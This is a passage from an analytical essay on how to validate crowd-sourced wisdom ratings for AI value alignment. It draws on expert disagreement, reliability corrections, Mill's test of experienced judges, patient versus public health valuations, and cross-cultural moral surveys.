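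Clinical ethics consultants often disagree too, though they have a better claim to practical expertise than philosophers solving trolley problems, because doctors and families act on their advice. In the early 1990s, people attending an annual meeting of the Society for Bioethics Consultation answered a questionnaire about seven invented patients in a persistent vegetative state (awake but unaware). The cases varied in what the patient had requested in advance and what the family wanted. Respondents broadly agreed only on the case in which the patient's instructions and the family both favoured ending life-prolonging treatment, where 93% recommended stopping all of it. Their recommendations in the other six varied considerably and depended partly on whether they would want such treatment themselves.

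The designers of MedEthEx, an early program for advising physicians, trained it on one ethicist's verdicts. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* explains that the program required a single definitive answer to each training case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Anyone who scores wisdom ratings against a panel also has to decide how to handle disagreement among its members.

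### How expert disagreement limits a correlation

If experts disagree with one another, the public can't agree closely with all of them, however wise it is. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out in 1904 how much this kind of unreliability lowers a correlation.

Suppose that a group's average rating of each pair of values has two components: a stable part, which would reappear if similar people rated the pair again, and random error. Reliability can then be expressed as a number between 0 and 1, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the stable part. The crowd's random errors have nothing to do with the experts' errors. They add variation to each set of ratings without adding anything that the two sets have in common, so the correlation shrinks:

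observed correlation = stable correlation × √(crowd's reliability × experts' reliability)

The stable correlation can't exceed 1, so the square root is the highest correlation that researchers could expect to observe.

If the crowd's ratings have a reliability of 0.81 and the panel's verdicts 0.64, the ceiling on their observed correlation is √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.72. Researchers who observe a correlation of 0.54 can divide it by this ceiling to estimate the correlation between the two groups' stable judgments, which is 0.54 / 0.72 = 0.75. In this example, much of the apparent disagreement between the public and the experts comes from disagreement within each group.

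This correction can also make the ratings look better than they are. If the researchers had underestimated the panel's reliability as 0.49, they would have calculated a ceiling of 0.63 and a corrected correlation of 0.86. The formula removes only random error. If both groups lean towards fashionable values, that lean is part of their stable views, so the correction doesn't remove it.

Adding experts to the panel is better than applying a larger correction for its unreliability. If individual experts' verdicts correlate 0.25 with one another, the average verdict of five experts has a reliability of about 0.63, and that of 20 experts about 0.87. With the same crowd, increasing the panel from five to 20 would raise the ceiling on the correlation between crowd and panel from 0.71 to 0.84.

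Disagreement among ethicists may reflect their moral theories rather than random error. Suppose half the panel are utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on well-being, and half are Kantians, who put more weight on duties to individuals. Recruiting more of each would make the average more stable, but both camps might reject it. Cholbi (2018) argues in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* that moral expertise consists partly in knowing the correct or best moral theory. If he is right, at most one camp can be fully expert, and averaging the two dilutes the more expert answers. Researchers should at least report the public's agreement with each camp separately, since a correlation of 0.5 with the whole panel could mean moderate agreement with everyone or strong agreement with only half.

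In 2021 Jennifer Allen and colleagues compared ratings of 207 news articles by three professional fact-checkers and 1,128 Americans recruited online. Facebook's algorithms had flagged the articles for checking. The fact-checkers researched each article, while the laypeople read only its headline and opening sentence. The fact-checkers' ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another. The average ratings of small, politically balanced groups of laypeople correlated about as strongly with the fact-checkers' average.

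The small crowd did well, but not quite as well as another fact-checker would have. The comparison slightly favors the crowd, because the average of three fact-checkers' ratings contains less random error than one fact-checker's. If the fact-checkers typically correlate 0.62 with one another, a fourth should correlate about 0.72 with the average of the first three.

The fact-checkers could also trace a quotation or find the original document, so their verdicts rested partly on facts independent of both groups. An ethicist can read more arguments than the public has, but cannot look up whether curiosity is wiser than discipline.

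Allen and colleagues also looked at which laypeople agreed most with the fact-checkers. People who did better on tests of reflective thinking and political knowledge agreed more, as one would expect if the fact-checkers were right. Supporters of the Democratic Party also agreed more. They may have judged the articles better, or they may have had similar politics to the fact-checkers, and the correlation between their ratings and the fact-checkers' fits both explanations.

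### When experts hold the popular view

The public and the experts may agree almost perfectly because the experts have nothing distinctive to say. This possibility arises with the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT). Some of its questions ask how strongly a pictured face expresses a given emotion, and others ask how well various responses to a situation would help someone manage their feelings. Many of these questions have no established right answer, so the designers created two scoring keys from people's responses. The general key gives an answer more credit if more ordinary people chose it. The expert key works the same way but uses the answers of 21 emotion researchers.

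In an analysis the designers published in 2003, the popularity of each answer among some 2,000 ordinary people correlated 0.91 with its popularity among the researchers. People's total scores under the two keys correlated about 0.98, so the choice of key hardly mattered.

The correlation of 0.98 could mean that 2,000 ordinary people collectively reproduced expert judgment. It is also compatible with another explanation, that the researchers may have answered many of the questions from common sense, as any other educated person would. In that case, the expert key would be another sample of popular opinion, drawn from only 21 people.

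The researchers agreed with one another more than ordinary people did, particularly on questions where research offers clearer answers, such as recognizing emotions in faces. This suggests that their expertise helped on those questions. It is weaker evidence that expertise helped on questions about managing feelings, which are closer to the questions used to build a moral graph.

An expert key is supposed to give credit to people who notice something most others miss, but it can do so only where the experts disagree with popular opinion.

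When researchers use an expert panel to check wisdom ratings, they could calculate a partial correlation that holds the prevalence of each value fixed, and also look separately at the pairs where the experts prefer the less common value. If the public also rates that value as wiser, popularity can't easily explain the agreement. If the ratings match the experts' verdicts only when the experts prefer the more common value, the match is weak evidence of wisdom. A study should therefore include enough pairs where experts are expected to prefer the less common value.

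### Whether anyone can tell who the experts are

All these comparisons assume that the researcher has found people who judge moral questions better than the public does. The philosopher Sarah McGrath argued in 2008 that such experts may exist but that we can't identify them, even if we happen to be experts ourselves. We can judge weather forecasters by comparing their forecasts with the weather, but she says that moral judgment has no "independent check" that is free of serious controversy itself (quoted in Sherman 2014, *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*). Moral philosophers also haven't converged on the same answers, despite long study.

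She also doubts that a course in ethics is the right qualification. She suggests it is just as plausible that the best moral training is being raised by virtuous people who spend little time on arguments. Many laypeople might agree, since Schmittat and Burgmer (2020), in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, found that people associate moral experts with a virtuous character, which a university appointment doesn't establish.

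Cholbi raised a related difficulty in 2007, known as the credentials problem. People who need an expert's moral advice can't tell whether it is correct, because anyone who could tell wouldn't need it. He considered the problem insurmountable at the time, but his 2018 paper is more hopeful. Non-experts can at least notice when supposed experts contradict themselves, can't explain why they treat two similar cases differently, or have no answer to basic objections. These checks could disqualify a bad panellist. But as Cholbi concedes, a utilitarian and a Kantian might both pass them while giving opposite advice.

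In 2001, Alvin Goldman offered a fuller list for laypeople choosing between experts who disagree, whatever the subject. They can watch how well each side answers the other's arguments, see how many other experts agree with each, and check the experts' qualifications and their reputation among peers. They can also look for interests or biases that might distort an expert's judgment, and examine each expert's past record. Goldman added that the number of people who agree is weak evidence when they all follow a single leader and would believe whatever he said. A panel of ethicists who all trained under the same few professors has the same weakness as Condorcet's voters do when their errors have a common cause.

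He thought that the past record might be the best evidence of all. Most people can't follow an astronomer's calculations, but they can check whether an eclipse happens on the day the astronomer predicted. A child psychologist could build a similar record by predicting which children will still be doing their homework in six months under strict routines, and which will do it after a parent has encouraged their interests. A good record would be a reason to trust the psychologist about the effects of discipline and curiosity. But the choice between them also depends on how much a parent should care about a child's achievement compared with the child's enjoyment, which the record would not show. McGrath's objection therefore applies in full to only part of the homework question, though perhaps the most important part.

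Sherman points out an awkward consequence of her position. If we can't identify anyone as a better moral judge than anyone else, and ought to give equally good judges equal weight, we should follow large majorities. She tentatively thinks that human cloning is not inherently wrong, but a Gallup poll found that a large majority of Americans disagreed, so the argument would require her to become highly confident that they were right. On this view, the number of people who hold a value would be the best available guide to its wisdom, and a moral graph could add nothing to an opinion poll.

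McGrath later accepted an exception when pressed by another philosopher, Nathan King. She agreed that abolitionists had good reason to trust their own judgment over their opponents', because financial interests in the slave trade had skewed the opponents' views. The abolitionists could recognize this bias without an independent check on morality, because people already knew that money distorts judgment on other subjects.

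Sherman builds his reply on this exception. He looks for disadvantages that make people more likely to be wrong, rather than trying to identify experts. He then asks which opinion is most common among people without those disadvantages, even if those people are a small minority. A disadvantage counts if most people who have considered it agree that it is one, and if those who have it would probably agree on reflection. There should also be a plausible explanation of why they haven't noticed it. His examples are refusing to consider that one might be mistaken, resisting new ideas because they are new, and not knowing about common errors of reasoning.

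This would be a useful way to choose a panel because it rests on faults that also damage judgment where answers can be checked. In his last example, Sherman expects people who have learned about biases to be more on their guard, but among the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested, those familiar with framing effects were no less prone to them. Sherman also applies the method himself, holding that most people with the relevant training support same-sex marriage and gender equality, but he describes this as his impression. Even if he is right, their agreement may reflect a shared social world as well as better reasoning.

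Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, makes a more direct case for the reliability of moral philosophers. He starts with an ordinary person deciding how much to give to charity. If she gathers facts, considers other points of view and looks for her own biases, she will expect her later judgment to be better than her first reaction, since otherwise the effort would be pointless. If she also gets much more time, reads what others have written on the question, and has to defend her view against well-informed critics, she becomes something like a moral philosopher. Lohmar thinks each step should make her more reliable.

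The experiments on order and wording don't refute this, because a 15-second delay is very different from months of reading and criticism. But they show that training can leave a bias intact, so the improvement needs testing. Lohmar also assumes, much as Condorcet did in order to trust a majority, that ordinary people are right about moral questions somewhat more often than chance. Philosophers count as experts in his sense only if they do better than both chance and the public, and he infers that they do better than chance from his assumption about the public. A panel chosen on these grounds therefore can't independently confirm that the public's judgments are better than chance.

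A researcher could still use parts of both arguments without deciding who is a moral expert. Raters could take a short quiz on what psychologists have found about children's motivation, and say what evidence would change their minds. The preference for curiosity would gain modest support if it grew stronger as the researcher excluded the least informed and most rigid raters, but would look much more like fashion if it disappeared.

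## Agreement with people who have lived through the situation

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed ranking two pleasures by asking people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, it is the more desirable, and if they disagree, the majority decides. Someone who has never read a poem is therefore not qualified to judge whether poetry is better than darts. Mill thought there was no other way to find out. Gibbs (1986), in *Higher and Lower Pleasures*, interprets him as saying that only the feelings and judgment of experienced, competent people can measure pleasures.

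The test suits the moral graph because each arrow describes a move from one value to another. Parents who first emphasized discipline and later curiosity can report whether they still needed the old value, while most raters could only judge whether a story about the change sounded plausible. It is also easier to verify that someone has raised a ten-year-old than that an ethicist has good moral judgment.

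Unlike Mill, Klingefjord and colleagues think people can evaluate moral reasoning about situations they haven't lived through. The Meaning Alignment Institute took the votes on stories as evidence that people can assess gains in wisdom "even outside their own experience". But those votes mainly show that raters agreed with one another, as they might if they shared a stereotype about strict parents. Klingefjord and colleagues also give Mill some support when they argue that values cards are hard to fake because people learn what a value makes them attend to only by acting on it regularly. If so, raters who have never acted on a value don't know it very well.

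Mill's test has to be extended somewhat to cover values, because he was asking which pleasure is better for the person who has it, and he excluded preferences that come from a feeling of moral obligation. A woman who has had an abortion knows what the decision was like, but she doesn't learn from it whether a fetus has a right to life. She may know which kinds of advice helped, which is relevant to the trial's question of how a chatbot should advise someone in that position. In the homework case, parents have experienced only one side of the situation, so a good panel would also include adults who remember being the child.

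### The rise of "Informed Autonomy"

The 2023 trial included such a test, using the abortion scenario. The team used a language model to find interviews in which the participant explicitly mentioned having or considering an abortion. It found 60, which had produced 20 different values. The most common, "Informed Autonomy", came from 22% of these conversations, or about 13. As votes came in, this value rose in rank under PageRank but slipped slightly when ranked by direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as some evidence that their method brings out expertise without anyone having to name the experts.

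It is unclear who these experts were. The paper calls them women who had considered an abortion, and its abstract mentions women who had "solicited abortion advice". The model's instructions didn't mention sex or advice. The model would also have missed anyone who had had an abortion but didn't tell the chatbot.

A bigger problem is that the team chose the value because it was popular within the group. "Informed Autonomy" may have been just as common among everyone else who discussed the scenario, but the paper doesn't give that figure. If 22% of the others also expressed it, it was just a popular value. If only 5% did, its rise would be much more interesting, because most raters would have favoured a value that people mainly learn from experience.

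Some of the votes may also have come from the value's supporters. The software matched stories to participants' own cards, so people who had just expressed "Informed Autonomy" were likely to judge stories about it.

The difference between the two rankings is also weak evidence about whether "Informed Autonomy" deserved to rise. Under PageRank, a value can climb because the values below it have received new arrows, so "Informed Autonomy" could rise without winning more direct votes.

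Even without these problems, the test covers only one value in one scenario. If ranks drifted at random, any given value would have roughly an even chance of rising. The abstract says the process "often" brings expert values to the top, but the paper reports this test only for "Informed Autonomy".

Another interview in the paper shows that experience doesn't always lead to autonomy. One participant said that when she thought she was pregnant in college, she would have had an abortion. She told the chatbot that her faith had since matured and she was no longer pro-choice. Her card, "Religious Adherence", tells ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that she could not encourage anyone to follow a false religion, and finally accepted the card "only with fellow Christians", a condition the card left out. She is a fairly good witness by Mill's standard because she has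 held both views, but other participants judged a different value, "Faith-anchored personal growth", to be the wisest in that part of the graph.

A stronger test would ask all participants directly about their experience before anyone had seen the rankings, and then track all 20 values. If each value had an independent, even chance of rising, 15 or more would rise only about 2% of the time, so chance would be an unlikely explanation for that result. (The values aren't quite independent, because one can rise only by passing another.) The researchers would also need a comparison group of people who discussed the same scenario without having lived through it. They could then check whether the values distinctive of the experienced group did better than equally common values from the comparison group, counting only votes from people outside the experienced group.

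Some of this may be possible with the existing data, which the institute has released. Klingefjord and colleagues also suggest that future versions could replace GPT-4's stories with real changes of mind from participants' interviews. The participants who described those changes would be much closer to Mill's judges than the present raters are.

### How patients and the public rate the same illnesses

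For decades, health economists have compared the judgments of people who have lived with a health condition with those of people who haven't. Health services choosing between treatments often score each state of health on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead, with negative scores for states that seem worse than death. Multiplying the score by the years a person spends in that state gives quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. The scores depend on people's judgments, and there are no known correct values to check them against.

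Researchers usually get these scores in one of three ways. In a time trade-off, people say how many years in full health would be as good as, for example, ten years in the state. If they answer seven, the state scores 0.7. In a standard gamble, they give the lowest chance of full health for which they would risk immediate death to escape the state, and that chance is the score. On a visual analogue scale, they rate the state by marking a point on a line.

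The two main attempts to pool the results disagree. *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences* (Dolders, Zeegers and colleagues, 2006) combined 78 estimates from 33 articles and found practically no average difference. *Mind the gap* (Peeters, 2011) reports a later analysis of 30 studies, which found that patients gave higher scores than non-patients. The gap was 0.20 standard deviations, so the average patient's score was higher than about 58% of non-patients' scores. The difference was 0.05 points on the time trade-off and 0.04 on the visual scale, but not significant on the standard gamble. Peeters suspects that the earlier analysis wrongly treated several estimates from the same people as independent.

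The gap was 0.67 standard deviations when patients rated their own health and non-patients rated a description, but only 0.14 when both groups rated a description. Only six of the 40 estimates involved patients' own health, and the contrast is not statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. If the contrast is real, it matters for how researchers use an experienced panel. Experienced parents who read the astronomy story may agree with other raters because everyone is reacting to the same few paragraphs, and they might give quite different answers about their own homes.

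Working with patients may also bring a person's ratings closer to those of patients. On the visual scale, members of the public gave lower scores than patients, but professionals and people close to patients did not. So a teacher who has watched many families argue about homework might be a reasonable panel member.

Comparing average scores can also miss the disagreement that matters most for a moral graph. An arrow depends only on order, and if patients scored every illness 0.05 higher than the public, the two groups would still rank the illnesses in the same order. But some studies find that the groups give different weight to different aspects of health. In *Development of a value-based scoring system for the MobQoL-7D*, people with impaired mobility scored health states an average of 0.039 higher than the public did, and also weighted the aspects of life with impaired mobility differently.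 In *Swedish experience-based value sets for EQ-5D health states*, which used about 45,000 people's ratings of their own current health, anxiety and depression lowered the scores most. According to *To What Extent Do Patient Preferences Differ From General Population Preferences?*, 1,700 German and Spanish patients with rheumatism or diabetes gave more weight than the public to mobility, self-care or usual activities.

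These differences are not all in the same direction, perhaps because the studies used different tasks and illnesses. But they show that an experienced panel could reverse some of the public's rankings even if the two groups' average scores were close.

### Why their ratings differ

A striking example of the gap comes from Sweden. For years, many health economists used scores based on the judgments of about 3,000 members of the British public, who rated imagined states of health by how many years of life they would trade to avoid them. About a third of the 243 states scored below zero, meaning worse than dead. In *People in states worse than dead*, Bernfort, Gerdle and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 6,600 Swedes aged 65 or over and found 115 who were living in such states. About 45% of them said they were fairly happy or happy. Reporting happiness is different from trading away years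 of life, and older Swedes may differ from the British public in other ways. Still, it is hard to believe that most of these people would have been better off dead.

One explanation is that people adapt. *Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson et al., 2020) reviews 82 articles that argue for using either patients' or the public's ratings, and adaptation is important to both sides' arguments. A cyclist who loses the use of their legs may take up wheelchair sport, get good at it and come to care about different things. People who imagine paralysis tend to overlook this. But patients may also lower their expectations, deny how bad things are, or forget what full health was like. Some of the articles compare such patients to a "happy slave", whose contentment doesn't make slavery good.

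Illness can also change the standards people use, which researchers call *response shift*. After a year of severe pain, someone may rate a day 7 out of 10 that they would once have rated 4. This is less of a problem for moral graph raters, because they compare two values directly instead of using a scale, but their answers can still shift if experience changes what they care about.

The public also makes mistakes when imagining an illness, because people tend to think about the shock of becoming ill and what they would lose, and forget the parts of life that would carry on as before. GPT-4's stories could have a similar effect on raters, since the stories focus on the moment when someone discovers a new value and leave out the ordinary months that follow.

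Some of the gap may come from how researchers measure it. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, think measurement explains most of the observed difference. The absence of a clear gap on the standard gamble fits their view, although Peeters attributes that absence to people's dislike of risk, which pushes everyone's scores towards the top of the scale.

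### Whose ratings should guide policy

England still uses the public's ratings. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) reports that since 27 August 2026 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on which treatments to fund, has used new scores based on the judgments of 1,200 British adults. NICE had argued that the old scores, collected in the early 1990s, were unlikely to reflect "current societal preferences". Sweden's agency for pricing medicines prefers ratings from people who have the condition. *Estimating a social value set for EQ-5D-5L in Sweden* reports that the agency says patients know their condition best, while supporters of the public's ratings say that taxpayers pay for health care.

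Both sides also say their choice protects patients, and both are partly right. Suppose the public scores a chronic illness at 0.60 and patients score it at 0.65. Keeping someone with the illness alive for ten years is worth 6 QALYs by the public's score and 6.5 by the patients'. Curing someone who would have lived those ten years anyway is worth 4 by the public's score and 3.5 by the patients'. Using the patients' score therefore raises the calculated value of saving their lives and lowers that of curing them.

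Helgesson and colleagues argue that much of this dispute confuses who has the right to decide with who judges accurately. Taxpayers may have a right to decide how to spend their money, but that doesn't make them good judges of what it is like to be paralysed. On accuracy alone, the review cautiously favours patients because they are better informed. It also argues that patients probably don't exaggerate to get treatment, since their higher scores make cures look less valuable.

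The same two questions apply to the moral graph. The public may have a right to decide how chatbots treat people, and using a representative sample of 500 Americans helps respect that right. It doesn't follow that the sample can tell whether curiosity is wiser than discipline. NICE can defend its scores as an up-to-date record of what society prefers, but that defence isn't enough for the moral graph, which is supposed to find wiser values than a vote would.

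### When experience changes the judge

The philosopher L. A. Paul raised a deeper problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people things they couldn't have known beforehand and change what they care about. She imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted all say it is wonderful, but they now have a vampire's tastes, so their enthusiasm doesn't settle whether a human should accept. Her main real-life example is having a child. Similarly, parents who have spent five years following a son's interests may have stopped caring much about his grades. If they say curiosity turned out to be wiser, they may be judging by values they acquired during those five years.

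Moral Graph Elicitation partly addresses this by requiring the new value to serve what really mattered about the old one, in this case achievement and personal growth. Researchers could therefore ask the parents whether their son is achieving what they originally wanted for him, as well as whether they are glad they changed. A parent who says "no, but I no longer mind" has moved on to a different concern, which shouldn't count towards an arrow under the paper's definition. This question helps more with small changes than with large ones. Someone who has lost or found religious faith may no longer describe the old concern in a way that their former self would accept.

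People may also defend whatever path they took. Patients tend to rate their own health higher than outsiders do even though they didn't choose to be ill, so people who made a difficult choice could be even more inclined to think well of it. Researchers can estimate this effect by comparing people who switched in each direction. Suppose 80% of parents who switched from discipline to curiosity now prefer curiosity, while only 20% of those who switched the other way do. The average is 50%, so the answers show only loyalty to the latest choice. If the figures were 90% and 50%, the average would be 70%. Loyalty would still account for 20 points in each direction, but something else would also be leading parents to prefer curiosity.

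The abortion test could have used a similar comparison. Some participants had had an abortion, and others had considered one and decided against it, but the team's search grouped them together. If both groups had favoured "Informed Autonomy", it would be hard to dismiss that preference as a justification of either choice.

Comparing people who switched in opposite directions leaves out everyone who never switched. Parents for whom discipline worked well had little reason to try anything else, so a panel of switchers contains many people for whom the first approach failed. Mill's test makes this worse, because few people know both sides of any important choice. Mill noticed that some people gave up the higher pleasures after enjoying them, and he replied that they must already have lost the capacity to enjoy them. That may be true of some, but a researcher who reasoned this way could disqualify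 every parent who went back to discipline, and the panel would then favor curiosity whatever the evidence. Researchers have to fix the rules for who counts as experienced before anyone knows what the panel prefers.

People who once lived by a different value may also misremember it. Helgesson and colleagues cite evidence that people's recollections of past health follow their present health more closely than their health at the time. It is better to question the same people before, during and after a change. *An experience- and preference-based EQ-5D-3L value set* did this with patients who had broken a bone, following them for 18 months as they passed through several states of health. Even then, changes in the patients' standards may have substantially affected their ratings.

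For homework, researchers could ask families to try a strict routine for one school term and follow the child's interests for another, in random order. The panel would then include families who would never have switched on their own. Nobody could run that experiment on abortion, so most people on an abortion panel will know one outcome from experience and can only imagine the other.

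## Agreement across cultures

An American crowd, a panel of American ethicists and a panel of American parents might all prefer curiosity to discipline because curiosity is currently popular in the United States. Asking people who grew up elsewhere would test this explanation. If raters in Nigeria, China and Brazil also call curiosity wiser, that popularity is less likely to explain the American result.

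If ratings only followed local fashion, and fashion in each country were equally likely to favour either value, the majorities in six countries would all choose the same value about 3% of the time. If each majority instead had an 80% chance of recognizing the wiser value, all six would agree about 26% of the time. Unanimous agreement would therefore be evidence for recognition over fashion, because it is about eight times as likely under recognition.

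This calculation assumes that fashions in the six countries are independent. A value that is fashionable everywhere would win everywhere, so the most informative comparisons are between countries where different values are popular. Suppose 70% of Americans but only 30% of people in another country hold curiosity as their own value. If 75% of American raters and 35% of the others call it wiser, the ratings follow popularity in both places. If the figures are 75% and 65%, many raters in the second country have rated a value they don't hold as wiser, which local popularity can't easily explain.

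The 2023 moral graph can't provide this comparison because all 500 participants were American. Klingefjord and colleagues limited the study to one country because of cost, and say it is not yet known how well their method works in places such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates.

### Recent surveys in several countries

Several research teams have asked people in more than one country how AI should behave. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and, for each, picked the reply they preferred from four. Two replies expressed opposite values, such as traditional and secular values, a third was balanced, and the fourth was a language model's default answer.

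In all five countries, people's scores clustered around the balanced position, with many people on either side. This similarity is weak evidence that the countries agree, because someone who chose at random among the first three replies would also average near the middle. Some of the variation within countries is probably chance, since each person made only about seven choices on each of the two main dimensions of value. But if much of the variation is real, "the American view" describes many Americans badly, and comparing national majorities would hide most of the disagreement.

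For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people living in 19 countries ranked four replies to each of several sensitive requests. A model also ranked the replies, using OpenAI's written rules for its chatbots, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. All the participants could read English, and about a third lived in the United States, so they were less diverse than the number of countries suggests. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) compared Germany with the United States. People in both countries supported accuracy and safety most strongly and were more cautious about goals such as fairness, particularly in Germany.

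All three surveys measured what people prefer or support. A religious person may prefer a chatbot that mentions God without thinking that everyone who prefers a secular one is less wise. The surveys can't replace wisdom ratings, but they can show which values are common in each country, information that a cross-cultural test would need.

### How people recognize a wise person

Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents*, asked about the wisdom of people, not of values. Between 2019 and 2021, they questioned about 2,700 people in 12 countries according to the title, or 11 according to the methods section. The 16 groups were convenience samples, meaning researchers recruited whoever was within reach. They included university students in Canada and Peru, Meitei speakers in India and Sepedi speakers in South Africa. The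 team sorted the groups into eight cultural regions.

Participants considered ten people: a scientist, a doctor, a teacher, a politician, a religious person, a fair person, people aged 75, 45 and 12, and themselves. The researchers gave everyone except the participant a locally suitable name and a short description. Each participant compared one of the ten with the other nine, imagining them facing a difficult choice with no clear right answer. For each pair, they said which person would be more likely to do each of 19 things, such as "think logically" or "care for others' feelings", making up to 171 comparisons. Participants also rated how wise, knowledgeable and understanding each person was.

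The answers fell into two groups. Rudnev and colleagues call the first Reflective Orientation, which includes thinking before acting, thinking logically, controlling emotions and applying past experience. The second, Socio-Emotional Awareness, includes caring about others' feelings and recognizing that one might be wrong. Ratings of wisdom correlated 0.47 with Reflective Orientation and 0.23 with Socio-Emotional Awareness. When two people seemed equally reflective, participants tended to rate the more caring one as slightly less wise, unless both seemed highly reflective. For example, they rated the scientist wiser than the teacher, though they saw the two as about equally reflective and the teacher as more caring.

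To compare cultures on these dimensions, researchers need *measurement invariance*, which is evidence that a question measures the same thing in different groups. For a single dimension, the usual model is

answer to question *i* = *τ*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ × *f* + error

where *f* is how reflective the participant thinks someone is. The loading *λ*ᵢ is how strongly the answer depends on *f*, and *τ*ᵢ is the answer people give when *f* is zero. Configural invariance requires the same questions to belong to the same dimensions in every group. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings. Researchers who want to compare the groups' average scores usually require equal values of *τ*ᵢ as well, since otherwise one group might simply give higher answers.

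Rudnev and colleagues found partial metric invariance. Their measure of model fit, for which values above 0.9 are acceptable, was 0.922 when loadings could differ between regions and 0.901 when they had to be equal. It was 0.912 when the loadings could differ for only three of the 19 questions. Those three were about considering someone else's perspective, listening to nature or divinity, and being aware of bodily expressions. Considering someone's perspective was associated with being caring in the Chinese sample but with being reflective in the Indian samples, so respondents apparently understood the question differently.

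In a moral graph built in several languages, the translations of "wiser" may differ in meaning. If one suggests learning and another suggests prudence, raters who agree about the values could still answer differently, or raters who disagree could give the same answer. Researchers can't detect this with a single yes-or-no question. They could also ask whether the person in the story now understands better what matters, and whether the rater would advise a friend to make the same change, and then check whether the answers to these questions are related in the same way in each country.

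Regions agreed closely about which of the ten people were more reflective, with an average correlation of 0.97 between two regions, and less closely about socio-emotional awareness, with an average of 0.81. With only ten people, though, one obvious case can raise a correlation considerably. If two regions' scores for the nine adults were unrelated, but both regions put the 12-year-old three standard deviations below the adults' average, the correlation would still be 0.47. Rudnev and colleagues reran their analysis without the child and found almost the same loadings, which supports the two dimensions but not the correlations between regions.

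Participants also consistently rated people of higher status as more reflective, with the doctor and the scientist rated highest. Rudnev and colleagues connect this with an old finding in sociology, that societies rank the prestige of occupations in much the same way. Doctors may well be more reflective than average, but participants could rate them that way without knowing any reflective doctors. People in very different cultures can therefore give the same answer because they admire the same professions. Agreement about values may arise in a similar way, if people around the world associate curiosity with scientists and successful entrepreneurs, and strict routines with factory work.

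In another result, people in many cultures agreed on something that is probably wrong. In most of the societies, participants rated themselves as more socially and emotionally aware than most of the other people on the list. Rudnev and colleagues interpret this as self-flattery, and they found it in East Asia too.

Judging whether a person is wise is different from judging whether a value is wise, since someone can call a scientist wise without having any opinion about homework. But participants in this study associated wisdom with thinking about past experience and drawing lessons from it, which the narrator of the astronomy story does. It is therefore worth checking whether raters in the moral graph called the narrator wiser just for reflecting, whichever value the reflection led to.

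### What people endorse around the world

Studies of moral content are much larger, but they measured what people endorse. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), visitors to a website decided whom a self-driving car should save when its brakes failed. They made about 40 million decisions in 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences worldwide were for saving humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

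The researchers then grouped 130 countries by their answers and found three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for saving the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, which consists largely of Latin American countries and countries with French influence. People in the Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for humans over pets.

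These clusters may make the world look more divided than it is. The team standardized each preference before grouping the countries, so the clusters reflect how far each country is from the average. Two countries can both prefer to save the young and still end up in different clusters because one has a stronger preference. In a moral graph, both countries would have the same arrow.

But some of those shared arrows would be hard to defend as wise. In nearly all countries, people preferred to save women over men. Worldwide, they also showed a weaker but clear preference for saving executives over homeless people, which few moral philosophers would call wise. In 2017, a German government ethics commission proposed prohibiting any choice based on personal features such as age, which conflicts with the preference for saving the young, one of the three strongest on the site. The website asked "What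 should the self-driving car do?", not which principle was wiser, so its results can't show whether people would have endorsed these preferences as wise on reflection.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, used the same website to ask 70,000 people about three versions of the trolley problem. On average across countries, 81% of participants would sacrifice one person to save five by diverting the trolley, 72% would do so by diverting it onto a track where the person's body stops it, and 51% would do so by pushing a man off a bridge. Support for the three versions followed this order in all 42 countries, although the percentages varied.

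Local fashion is very unlikely to have produced the same order 42 times. The researchers attribute the order to basic mental processes that people everywhere share, but they don't conclude that it is morally correct. Shared mental processes would also explain the agreement if the order were wrong.

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, studied a broader range of societies using books and reports by anthropologists. They expected people everywhere to approve of seven kinds of cooperation: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property. They searched 3,460 paragraphs about 60 societies for signs that people considered each behaviour good or bad, and found 962. In 961 of these, people considered the behaviour good. The exception came from the Chuuk people of Micronesia,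 who reportedly admired someone who stole openly because it showed that he wasn't intimidated.

This is impressive evidence against the idea that anything can count as good somewhere. But the method was generous, since a mere mention of "property rights" counted as approval of property. On average, the records contained evidence for only 4.4 of the seven behaviours in each society. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religious belief in 15 cultures, warns that databases of this kind suffer from missing information, unrepresentative samples and outdated coding. Researchers have since used a computer program to search ethnographic texts for the seven morals, and it again found most of them in most societies and in all regions, with minor variations. Its results broadly matched the earlier coding by hand, although it searched the same kind of source for the same seven morals.

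Both versions studied what societies consider good, and neither asked anyone to choose the wiser of two goods. In a summary, *Seven Moral Rules Found All Around the World*, Curry and his co-authors say they had the impression that societies ranked the seven values differently. This possible difference in ranking is more relevant to a moral graph than the 961 cases of approval, because the graph consists of rankings. Nearly all parents might agree that discipline and curiosity are both good, but disagree about which should come first when a child won't do his homework.

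### Borrowing, shared samples and translation

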